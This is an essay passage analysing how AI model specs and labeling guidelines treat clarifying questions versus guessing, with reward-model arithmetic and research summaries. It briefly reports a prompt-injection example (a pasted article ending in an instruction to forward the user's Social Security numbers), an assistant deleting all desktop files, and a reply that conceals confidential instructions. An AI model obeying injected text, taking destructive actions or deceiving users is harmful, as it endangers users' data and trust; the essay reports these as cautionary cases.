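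OpenAI may need labelers less for this purpose than it did in 2022. In 2024 it was already working on ways for models to learn directly from the document, and its 2026 account mentions one, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. DeepMind did something related in 2022 when it gave the text of Sparrow's rules to a rule model.

OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it announced that it was releasing its test prompts. In March 2026 it added a larger set, Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each. So few examples can show whether a model has roughly the right habit, but not where it draws the line between requests to answer and requests to ask about.

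A labeler could still have used the Spec fairly easily, because most of its examples pair a request with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, like a preference comparison that has already been labeled. The general principles are harder to apply in labeling because they describe what the assistant should write, and a labeler can only choose among existing replies.

### May 2024: ask when the request is "markedly unclear"

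In the first edition, OpenAI told the assistant to ask clarifying questions "rather than guessing" when a request was "markedly unclear". The wording resembles the "too confusing" of the InstructGPT excerpt, but the examples apply it to much clearer requests. In one, a user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. The request is easy to understand but lacks the facts that would make the card personal, so the accepted reply suggests drawing on shared memories and asks for some from the past year. The rejected reply is a complete card full of general sentiments about love and partnership.

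Under the InstructGPT excerpt, a generic card would have passed because it answers the request and invents little. Five generic ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career would have passed too. OpenAI now rejected the generic card, explaining in a later edition that a completely generic one "would not really advance the conversation".

Another example distinguishes a guess from a stated assumption. A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". The assistant may ask whether the user means the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants, a Japanese baseball team. It may also list the San Francisco players and then invite the user to say if they meant another team. Giving the same list without that invitation is a violation. A labeler who followed this example would have had to reject a reply for not telling the user which team it had assumed. No line in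 OpenAI's 2022 excerpt required replies to state such assumptions.

The preference for questions applied only when a person was reading. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models could mark a message as non-interactive, meaning that a program would process the output, and the assistant was then to answer despite some ambiguity. In the example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript without saying where the new code will run. Asking where is a violation, since the program needs code and would receive a question. The accepted reply assumes a common environment, Node.js, and names it in a comment at the top of the code.

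Developers could also override this default. In one example, a developer gives the assistant a function for asking clarifying questions and forbids ordinary text. When a user asks the assistant to make code "more efficient", it uses the function to ask whether they care about running speed or memory use.

OpenAI treated requests with one innocent and one suspicious reading as a separate case. Someone who types only "legal insider trading" might want to learn which trades the law allows, so the assistant should explain that. It is a violation to refuse on the ground that insider trading is illegal. In February 2025 the company stated the general rule that the assistant should assume good intentions if some reasonable readings of an ambiguous request are acceptable. By contrast, Llama 2-Chat had wrongly treated Christmas crack, a candy, as a drug.

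### February 2025: answer and state the assumption

In February 2025, OpenAI renamed the passage from "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The assistant could now ask, state its assumptions, answer the most likely reading, suggest what further information would help, or combine these. It "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or the request was completely unclear or too hard to fulfill with the information given.

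A new example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows how far the default had moved toward answering without first asking for clarification. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota is a violation, even though the answer depends on it. In the 2024 edition, the only clarifying question that OpenAI rejected in its examples for this rule was one sent to a computer program.

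The Giants example changed too. The accepted replies no longer include the San Francisco roster with a closing note. They now include a San Francisco roster for a user whom the assistant remembers as a fan of that team. The general text still permits a stated assumption, so OpenAI may not have meant to forbid one here, but a labeler working from the examples would see a clarifying question accepted for the Giants and rejected for Rochester. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that one Rochester is a better guess than any one of the three Giants teams.

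| Request | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks about tone and memories | A generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | New York colleges, with an offer to cover another Rochester | Asks which Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which team, or uses a remembered preference | San Francisco roster with no basis for the choice |
| What a pill in a blurry photo is for | Asks for the medication's name | Guesses ibuprofen, or declines to answer |
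| Python code to translate for a program | Code with a comment naming the environment | Asks about the environment |

The assistant is supposed to choose by weighing the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of asking. OpenAI gives no formula, but the comparison can be written as one. If p is the chance that the guess is right, M the cost of a mistake and Q the cost of a question, the assistant should answer without asking when

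(1 − p) × M < Q

If a clarifying question takes the user one unit of effort and an unnoticed wrong answer wastes ten, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. If the assistant answers and states its assumption, the user can see a mistake and correct it in one message, so M falls to about one unit, roughly the effort a question takes. Answering is then better at almost any value of p, so stating the assumption is a good default in chat. The card is an exception because no first draft could contain the couple's memories, so p is close to zero. The pill is an exception because a user who trusts a wrong identification could come to harm.

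OpenAI made this passage a guideline, its lowest level of authority, which a user can override implicitly. A user who keeps replying "just pick one" has probably done that. A related passage has the highest level of authority, so users and developers can't override it. Under that passage, if the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer is presumably one that holds under several readings, like the coffee reply that covers both healthy adults and people with high blood pressure.

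Another guideline ranks answers to factual questions. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI counts ambiguity about what the user wants as a cause of uncertainty, so the ranking could also apply to underspecified prompts. A clarifying question would come closest to "no answer", in the middle. It would rank below a correct guess and above a wrong one, as it would with a labeler who had a particular meaning in mind.

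In the 2024 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, an example under fairness showed the assistant calling a user's nurse "her" without knowing the nurse's gender. In 2025 OpenAI moved the example to the passage on clarification, as a case of unnecessary assumption. The assumption is about a third person, whereas Sparrow's comparable rule covered only assumptions about the user.

The other is an example about secrecy, in which a user tries to find out whether the assistant has confidential instructions never to use a certain word. When the user asks whether it recognizes the phrase "Never use the word", the accepted reply treats the phrase as unfamiliar and asks for more context. OpenAI labels this a lie of omission. Anthropic's early model probably asked users to clarify distressing questions as a side effect of training, but here OpenAI chose a clarifying question to conceal something.

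### When the model acts for the user

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The user presumably wanted them sorted. OpenAI used the example to illustrate the risk that a model pursues the wrong goal. To reduce that risk, it wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. However, the example appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and includes no model reply, so it doesn't show labelers what the assistant should have done or asked.

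The instructions to the model in the same edition did mention irreversible mistakes, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse, but the accompanying examples were all about chat. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in September 2025 the company added two principles for models that act in the world, after it had released an agent that could do so. The assistant should act only within limits it has agreed with the user, and should minimize and disclose side effects the user can't undo.

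Both principles appear in the October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and one of its examples is close to the desktop case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The request doesn't define an unread newsletter, and some promotional emails might matter. The accepted reply proposes to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can recover them. The rejected reply starts deleting. Archiving limits the harm from a mistake even if the user answers carelessly.

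In another example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The user gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of the city, but no budget or flight preferences. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including nonstop flights and a $4,000 limit that it chose itself, and asks for corrections. In an ordinary reply, that limit would be invented context of the kind OpenAI warned about in 2022, but here the user sees it and has to approve it before the assistant spends any money.

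OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to ask for confirmation at every step, because users who are asked about trivial actions could start approving everything automatically, including important actions. Under the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the assistant should announce actions that a request logically requires but needn't ask about them, and it should seek approval for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. It should look for missing information in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. Where possible, it should keep working on preliminary steps while it waits for an answer.

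These changes also altered the advice for chat. Under another passage, which users can't override, the assistant should assume that people have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and should avoid trivial questions. Assuming average preferences is a workable way to fill in missing details when most people want the same thing. It helps less with "football", where the average depends on which people OpenAI has in mind, and the passage doesn't specify them.

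The edition is more cautious about requests that seem mistaken, such as when a user forgets to type "not" or pastes in text that contains someone else's instructions. In one example, a user asks the assistant to summarize a pasted article about productivity tips, and the last line is an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the last line. The instruction is clear, but the user may not have written it.

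### The 2026 updates

According to its release notes, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is a separate problem from missing information.

A larger revision followed on October 29. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that OpenAI dropped most of the rules on style.

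A new subsection called "consider context carefully" is the part most relevant to underspecified prompts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as explaining how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This extends the idea behind the Giants example, where the model used a remembered fact about the user instead of asking a question. Fewer requests should be underspecified for the model, since the user may have supplied a missing detail in an earlier conversation. The change also widens the gap between the context available to the model and that available to a labeler who sees only the prompt.

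The revision doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's basic approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism is that several principles already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so those examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. For decisions about whether to ask for clarification, the hard cases are pairs of similar requests that call for different replies, such as Rochester and the Giants.

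OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October text of the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In March, OpenAI had said the Spec was usually up to three months ahead of its models. A model's behavior when an edition is published is therefore poor evidence of how that edition affected its training.

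### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, setting out the values and judgment it wants the model to have. The document tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

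These examples concern how much to infer when the request is reasonably clear. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. The word "genuine" sets a threshold, as OpenAI's "markedly" does, and applying either word takes a similar amount of judgment. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, so Claude's confidence in an inference is not enough to justify it.

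The constitution treats unstated standards as part of the request. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix probably wants the code to stay in the same programming language, so the model should keep that language without needing to ask.

Anthropic says that stopping for an answer can waste a lot of time when Claude works alone on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a person while it keeps working, or make choices that are visible and easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Under this guidance, if a user said "clean up my desktop", Claude would sort the files without asking and stop before deleting any. OpenAI's rules on side effects lead to much the same result.

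Anthropic has been more explicit than OpenAI about who applies its document. It mostly uses Claude, which writes training conversations based on the constitution, produces replies that fit it and ranks possible replies. When it ranks replies, Claude does the work of a labeler, with the constitution as its guidelines. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic wrote its detailed page for human crowdworkers.

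### NVIDIA's helpfulness scale

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, released in 2023, contractors scored each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Labelers for HelpSteer2, released in 2024, scored the same five qualities.

HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale measures how close a reply comes to what the user wanted. A reply scores 4 if it fully matches the spirit of the request, 2 if it partly helps but misses the user's overall goal in some way, and 0 if it misses the essence of what the user wanted. Labelers need to know the user's goal to apply the scale, but most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and the labelers couldn't ask those users what they wanted.

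None of the five levels mentions clarifying questions, so labelers have to decide how to score one. A labeler who thinks the spirit of an unclear request is to get the right answer eventually could give it a 4, and another could give it a 1 because the user doesn't yet have anything to use. When the prompt sets a task, a question can't earn the top correctness score, which requires the reply to complete that task. A guess that happens to match the labeler's reading can score 4 on both scales.

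Under this scale, a response that states its assumption scores higher than one that asks a question, because it attempts the task. It may also score higher than a silent guess when the response doesn't match the labeler's reading of the prompt, since an offer to cover the other reading partly serves the user's goal. However, the scale gives no separate credit for telling the user that information is missing.

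NVIDIA originally left out examples on which labelers strongly disagreed, so it was most likely to exclude cases such as a clarifying question that one labeler scored 4 and another scored 1.

The 2025 successor, HelpSteer3, has more than 40,000 comparisons across general, technical, programming and multilingual tasks. Labelers compared two replies and recorded which they preferred and how strongly. A labeler can therefore prefer a clarifying question to a bad guess without deciding what score the question deserves, but only if one of the two replies includes one.

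### Points for asking

A rubric lists specific things that a reply should or shouldn't contain, each worth a number of points, so it can directly reward a clarifying question. A prominent example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from many countries wrote the rubrics, which together have more than 48,000 criteria. Each rubric belongs to one conversation, so the physician could decide what information that user had left out.

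Seeking context is one of HealthBench's seven themes and covers 594 of the conversations. It tests whether a model notices that important information is missing and asks for the details that would help most. Some of these conversations already contain enough information, so a model can't do well by asking every time. Anthropic had used its dog example to warn crowdworkers about the same fault, but as general advice.

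Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as low as minus 10 for something a reply shouldn't do. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In an invented example, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. A physician might award 8 points for asking the weight and 5 for explaining when to call a doctor, and take away 6 for giving a dose without knowing the weight. A reply that asks and explains would earn all 13 points, while one that gives a dose and explains would earn minus 1. A labeler asked only for an overall preference might have found the second reply more helpful.

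The physicians wrote the criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether a reply met each one. OpenAI found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Checking whether a reply asks for a child's weight is much easier than judging whether it should ask, which the physician had already decided. The grader also gives points for a question immediately, without having to predict the user's answer.

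OpenAI's o3 scored 60% overall on HealthBench when it was released, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, a model from a year earlier. OpenAI said even its best models had a lot of room to improve at seeking necessary context for underspecified questions. The overall scores combine all seven themes, so the gain doesn't by itself show that newer models ask better questions.

HealthBench is a test, and its rubrics don't show what labelers were told when they produced training data for these models. Its approach also requires an expert who can list the missing facts in advance. That is feasible for a child's medicine, where the relevant facts are well known, but harder for a Valentine's card, where almost any detail about the couple might help.

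## One request judged under each set of instructions

Suppose a user pastes in an email inviting them to dinner on Friday and types "Write a polite reply to this email", without saying whether they want to go. One reply accepts the invitation. Another declines it and gives a reason the user never mentioned, such as a trip. A third contains two drafts, an acceptance and a refusal without a reason. A fourth asks whether the user wants to go.

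### Ranking the four replies

OpenAI's 2022 excerpt comes closest to settling the case, because its warning against invented context uses almost the same request. A careful InstructGPT labeler would rank the refusal last, since OpenAI's example of a bad reply is also a refusal with made-up details. The two drafts should rank first, because one of them will suit the user, neither invents anything, and the instruction against long answers counts only weakly against a few extra sentences.

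The acceptance and the question are harder to place, because the wording of the instructions doesn't settle which is better. The acceptance assumes that the user wants to go, but OpenAI allowed assumptions that are "an implied part of the task", and a reply to an invitation normally has to contain a yes or a no. The line on clarification doesn't support the question, because the request isn't confusing. OpenAI gave different priorities to the labelers producing training data and those doing the final evaluations, so the first group would probably have preferred the acceptance and the second the question.

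If the refusal had given no reason, labelers would have little basis in the excerpt for ranking it above or below the acceptance. For replies that are similarly helpful but untruthful in different ways, OpenAI told labelers to rank lower the one more likely to harm the people most affected, and to mark a tie if that wasn't clear. Few labelers could say whether a false acceptance, which wastes the host's cooking, is worse than a false refusal, which makes the user miss the evening.

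OpenAssistant's stricter rule for volunteers puts both guesses at the bottom. Each conflicts with the possibility that the user wants to give the opposite answer, and the refusal's trip is also an unfounded assumption. The order of the top two is less certain. LAION told people writing replies to ask "instead" of answering, which favors the question, but told rankers to think about which reply best satisfies the request, which favors the two drafts. Rankers were also to penalize a reply if superfluous details made up a large part of it and obscured what the user wanted. The user will discard half of the two-draft reply, though a short label on each draft would prevent confusion. The most likely order, from best to worst, is the two drafts, the question, the acceptance and the refusal. However, a volunteer who considers the request clear, because the user obviously wants an email, would have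 only the ban on unfounded assumptions to apply and might rank the acceptance above the question.

The latest Model Spec, from October 2026, gives the same ranking if a labeler uses it as a manual, as OpenAI intended in 2024. Mowshowitz summarizes its advice on ambiguous questions as covering all the bases if possible and seeking clarification as needed. The two drafts cover all the bases here. He also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which counts against both the acceptance and the refusal.

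The October 2025 edition has the closest examples for both the question and the acceptance. In it, OpenAI (2025) rejects an unexplained San Francisco roster as "Guessing without any context", and an unexplained acceptance has the same fault. An acceptance that ended with an offer to write a refusal instead would resemble the accepted answer about colleges in Rochester, and might rank above the question. OpenAI's release notes for the two editions in between list no change to this guidance.

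Context could reverse the order. If the model's memory shows that the user has a hospital appointment on Friday evening, a draft that declines becomes the best guess, and its reason is no longer invented. But as Mowshowitz notes, the model isn't supposed to reveal private information when it uses context, so a good draft would decline without mentioning the hospital. A labeler who sees only the prompt can't tell this draft from one that declines without any basis.

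A wrong guess can do more harm if the assistant can send the email itself. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI wanted requests for confirmation to make clear what the assistant will send and to whom. It would be fine for the assistant to show the user both drafts and ask them to pick one, but sending either without asking would be a serious fault.

Sparrow's rules give a verdict on each rule but don't rank the responses. The refusal breaks the rule against assumptions about the user, because nothing in the dialogue supports the trip. The acceptance probably breaks it too. The question passes the rule on staying on topic but might fail the one on clearly addressing queries, and the two drafts pass both. Counting broken rules therefore puts the two drafts first but doesn't settle the order of the rest. DeepMind also had a rule against claiming to have feelings, and a very literal labeler could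 apply it to "I'd love to come", although Sparrow would be writing in the user's voice. This misreading is a little more likely because labelers read each rule on its own.

The rules may have had little effect anyway, since many of the labelers in DeepMind's preference task had probably never seen them. Sparrow was meant for answering questions, so writing a letter is at the edge of its intended use.

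### When the labeler's own wishes decide

Under Meta's published instructions for Llama 2, the ranking depends on what the labeler meant, because labelers wrote their own prompts. A labeler who wanted to go would rank the acceptance first and the two drafts second. One who wanted to decline would rank the two drafts first, or the refusal if its invented excuse suited them. Meta defined helpfulness as fulfilling the request, so the question would rank below any reply that contained a usable draft. It would rank above a draft with the wrong answer only if the labeler minded the mistake more than the delay.

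But a labeler paid to write prompts probably made up the dinner and may never have decided whether to go. Meta published nothing that would help in that case.

The Hugging Face sheet makes the decision just as personal, because labelers had to choose the reply they found more useful. They hadn't written the prompt, so they had to imagine receiving the invitation. Lambert had dropped OpenAI's warning against invented context, so the sheet gives no reason to rank the refusal last, and a labeler who dislikes dinner parties might rank it first. The two drafts are the safest choice. The question could easily come last, because either of the two faults listed on the sheet might count against it.

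### "start with where"

The user who sent the InstructGPT prompt "start with where" might be writing a database query, in which WHERE is a command, or learning English question words, or might have sent half a message by accident. No reply could cover every possibility, so the approach that worked for the dinner invitation doesn't work here.

The request is "too confusing" under OpenAI's instructions, so labelers who didn't skip the prompt should rank a clarifying question first. Sparrow's "stay on topic" rule allows a clarifying question but doesn't require one. The latest Model Spec also favors a question, unless earlier messages about a database make the meaning obvious.

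LAION tried to keep such prompts out. Reviewers could tag this one as lacking a clear request, or as spam, a label that covers opening messages unlikely to begin a conversation with an assistant. If it got through, a clarifying question would rank first under the rule on alternative interpretations. Under Meta's approach, the labeler who wrote the prompt would know what it meant and could reward a lucky guess. Lambert's sheet doesn't resolve the case, because a labeler who can't imagine sending the message can't say which reply would be more useful.

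| Instructions | Who wrote the prompts | Infer intent? | Penalize guessing? | Credit asking? | Remove unclear prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly customers, for comparisons | Yes | Only invented context | If the request is "too confusing" | Labelers could skip "very unclear" tasks |
| Sparrow | A model, for comparisons | No | Only assumptions about the user | Counts as on topic | No |
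| OpenAssistant | Other volunteers | No | Yes, if the reply could conflict with another reading | Yes | Yes, by tagging and review |
| Llama 2 | The labeler | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Hugging Face sheet | Someone else | No | No | No, and two listed faults could count against it | Only unfamiliar topics |
| Latest Model Spec | OpenAI, for its examples | Yes, using context | Yes, if the guess has no basis | Yes, as needed | No, the model has to reply |

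### Sixty percent want to go

Almost every set of instructions favors the two drafts for the dinner invitation, but labelers can choose them only if the model has written them. Suppose it has written only the acceptance and the question, and labelers judge as if they were the user, as they did for Meta. If 60% of them want to go, those labelers prefer the acceptance and the other 40% prefer the question.

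The reward model can't see their wishes, so the best it can do is reproduce the 60–40 split. Under the logistic function, that takes a difference in scores of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favor of the acceptance. That is a small lead, but reinforcement learning will still push the assistant toward accepting. A developer who shows users the highest-scoring of several candidates, as DeepMind did with Sparrow, would show the acceptance every time.

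To see whether this is good for users, assign each outcome a value. Let a right guess be worth 1 and a wrong one −1. A question is worth 0.5, because the user gets the right email after one extra message. If 60% of users want to go, the average value of the acceptance is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

The question is worth 0.5 to everyone, so asking is better. The reward model still scores the guessed acceptance higher, though no labeler made a mistake, because a plain comparison counts each preference as one vote regardless of its size. The acceptance beats the question by 0.5 for people who want to go and loses by 1.5 for people who don't.

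The result depends on the share being 60%. At 50%, the reward model scores the two replies equally. At 70%, it scores the acceptance 0.85 higher than the question, though the acceptance is worth only 0.4, less than the question. At 75%, the two are worth the same, and above that guessing is better. At 90%, the acceptance leads by 2.2 and is worth 0.8. The reward model therefore favors the wrong reply whenever the share is between 50% and 75%.

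More generally, if a wrong guess is worth x and a question is worth q, guessing is better when the share who want what the model guessed is above

(q − x) / (1 − x)

The reward model always switches between asking and guessing at one half. That threshold is right only if the value of a question is exactly midway between the values of a right and a wrong guess. If those values are 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0, and a question that users don't mind answering is worth more than 0.

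The value of −1 for a wrong guess is the most doubtful assumption. In an ordinary chat, the user can correct the draft in one message, so a wrong guess is only slightly worse than a question. If a wrong guess is worth 0.4, guessing is better whenever more than about 17% of users want to go, so the reward model is right to prefer the acceptance when 60% do. A value of −1 better fits an assistant that sends the email itself, or a mistake the user won't notice, like a medicine dose based on the wrong weight.

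The calculation also assumes that labelers want the same things as users. If 60% of labelers but 80% of users would go to the dinner, the acceptance is worth 0.6 and the reward model is right by luck. It also assumes that users will answer the question, and some won't.

Finally, it assumes that labelers follow their own wishes rather than a rule. If nine in ten OpenAssistant rankers had ranked the question first because LAION's guidelines told them to, a reward model trained on their individual votes would have scored it higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A written rule can correct the mistake that the comparison format introduces, if labelers follow it.

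Adding the two drafts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose they are worth 0.8 to everyone, since the user only has to delete one. People who want to go still prefer the plain acceptance, so it still wins 60–40, even though the two drafts are worth four times as much on average. If labelers saw all the replies and picked only the best, as in Sparrow's preference task, the question would get no votes, because everyone would prefer the two drafts to it.

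### When the strength of a preference matters

If labelers also recorded how much better the preferred reply was, the result could change. With the original values, the 60% who want to go prefer the acceptance by 0.5, which adds 0.3 to its side of the average. The other 40% prefer the question by 1.5, which adds 0.6 to its side. The question is therefore ahead by 0.3, the same as the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. When 60% of labelers prefer one reply, averaging the strengths reverses the result if the minority's preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's.

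OpenAI's labelers already recorded something similar when they gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7. If a wrong guess scores 1, a right guess scores 7, and the question scores at the matching point in between, the acceptance averages 4.6 and the question 5.5. But OpenAI trained its reward model only on the rankings. Averaging scores is also imperfect, because one labeler's 5 may be another's 6.

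Meta's margins also used the strength of preferences, but they help much less than averaging. If the labelers who want to go call the acceptance "slightly better" and the others call the question "significantly better", the acceptance still leads by about 0.40 even with Meta's larger margins, almost the same as before.

Meta's method has little effect because a very strong preference can count at most twice as much as a negligible one. When two replies have equal scores, the loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.5 if there is no margin, and a larger margin raises the gradient to at most 1. In the dinner example, the very strong preference should count three times as much as the weaker one on the other side.

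For a 60–40 split, Meta's larger margins put the question ahead only if the majority call their preference "negligibly better" and the minority call theirs "better" or "significantly better". With the smaller margins, no combination of grades puts it ahead. At 55–45, either set puts the question ahead if the majority choose "slightly better" and the minority choose "significantly better". When the majority exceeds two thirds, no margin could put the question ahead, although with these values asking remains the better choice up to 75%.

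## Whether the instructions changed how models treat unclear requests

The dinner example, in which 60% of users want to go, uses invented values, but experiments on real models support part of it. Early chat models asked for clarification less often than people did, and researchers have made models ask more often by changing how the labels are produced. Nobody has shown that the wording of a guideline has this effect, because no published study has trained the same model under two versions of its labeling guidelines.

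### Judging the exchange instead of the reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that assistants rarely ask clarifying questions because labelers judge only the immediate reply, before a question can help. They proposed letting labelers answer the question and read the assistant's next message before choosing between replies.

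The test used simulated labelers. It drew on public collections of short factual questions, to which different people had often given different correct answers, with one simulated user for each answer. The assistant proposed a direct answer and six clarifying questions. A second model played the users and replied to each clarifying question, and the assistant then answered each user separately. The direct answer and each clarifying question were scored by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

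If six in ten people who type "What's the capital?" mean France, "Paris" scores 0.6. "Of which country?" scores 1, provided the assistant uses the replies correctly. The method therefore corrects the mistake in the dinner example, but it can err in the other direction. If 95 in 100 people mean France, asking still scores higher, 1 to 0.95, because the method penalizes asking only in a tie.

The table shows results for three small models trained to ask a question every time. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a system finds more of the answers users expected and gives fewer wrong ones.

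| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Adding preferences from a conventional reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Adding preferences based on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences based on the final answers beat the conventional ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every candidate in this comparison was a clarifying question, so the gap reflects the quality of the questions, not how often the models asked them.

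Another experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. After training to imitate examples of each, Llama 2 asked 12% of the time, Llama 3 40% and Gemma 43%. Training on the new preferences raised the rates to 56%, 57% and 61%, and raised F1 by 0.9 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that labels can change how often a model asks. But Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't train a matching model on single-reply labels, so their explanation of why ordinary assistants rarely ask is still, in their own word, speculation.

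The models were also poor at deciding when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. Asking every time gave the highest F1, even on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it always asked first. One possible reason is that the simulated users knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have given hints.

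*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two small models that learned from demonstrations to handle conversations about financial data. They quickly got better at choosing between asking a clarifying question and answering, but their performance was still limited mainly by how well they answered after the user replied. A labeler who judged the whole exchange might therefore mark down a sensible question because the model's later answer was wrong.

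### Less clarification than people

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with people in three kinds of conversation: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They gave the model each real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the expert's next message, and compared that message with what the human expert had written.

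The model was on average 77.5% less likely than people to do any of three things that help speakers understand each other: ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. The figure covers all three, though it is often read as being about clarifying questions, which were rare even among people. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model did so in 0.6%. Supporters asked in 3.1% of theirs and the model never did.

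Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in stages to see when the gap appeared. Imitating demonstrations made no clear difference. The longer they trained the model on preference comparisons, the less often it asked for clarification at the same points as people. However, the share of its messages that asked for clarification didn't fall. It was 0.47% before preference training and 0.93% after, both with wide margins of error.

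They found that preference training cut the rate of the three behaviors in another set of models by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the algorithm. Other researchers had trained these models on human feedback that included the OpenAssistant data and Anthropic's. One might have expected an increase, since OpenAssistant had the strictest published rule against guessing and Anthropic gave credit for eliciting information. But the drop is weak evidence about the effect of either set of guidelines, because the training data also included a third dataset and the averages include acknowledgments.

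The preference data for Mistral contained a plausible cause. Of the preferred replies, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model produced these preferences, so human labelers ignoring their instructions can't explain the difference. The count includes questions that don't seek clarification, such as offers of more help.

A prompt telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary made it ask more often but did not improve its timing. In the support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, compared with 28% of the supporters' messages. Requests for clarification rose from none to 1.2%, but they matched the points where people had asked for clarification no better than chance. These results may not hold for later models.

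### How judges treat a clarifying reply

Labelers often disagree about underspecified prompts, and one proposed remedy is to have models judge instead. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, found that labelers had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They attributed about a fifth of the conflicts they sampled at least partly to underspecification. A model judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that labelers had disagreed on and 73% of the others, so its verdicts didn't show where people might disagree.

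The judge gave replies that covered several readings of an unclear prompt an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.94. This preference may be reasonable, since covering several readings gives the user something to use immediately, as the two drafts did for the dinner invitation. The experiment has no human scores for comparison, and it doesn't separate prompts that a single reply can cover from prompts like "start with where".

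The pattern also appeared in WildBench, a test built from real conversations with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, eight of which were underspecified. In six of those, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a developer using such a test to choose between model versions would have some reason to prefer the one that guessed.

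Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of opinions instead of one score. These models distinguished response pairs that divided labelers from other pairs somewhat better than chance (0.58 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance), while ordinary reward models were at or below chance. A developer could use such a model to flag prompts on which labelers would probably disagree, and then have the assistant ask which reading the user meant or cover both.

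Malaviya and colleagues compared three conditions: no one received the missing facts, only the evaluators received them, or both the evaluators and the models writing the replies received them. The difference between the last two helps show whether it is worthwhile for a model to ask for the missing facts.

| Human votes | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added facts | 40% | 49% | 11% |
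| Facts for the evaluators only | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Facts for evaluators and models | 53% | 33% | 14% |

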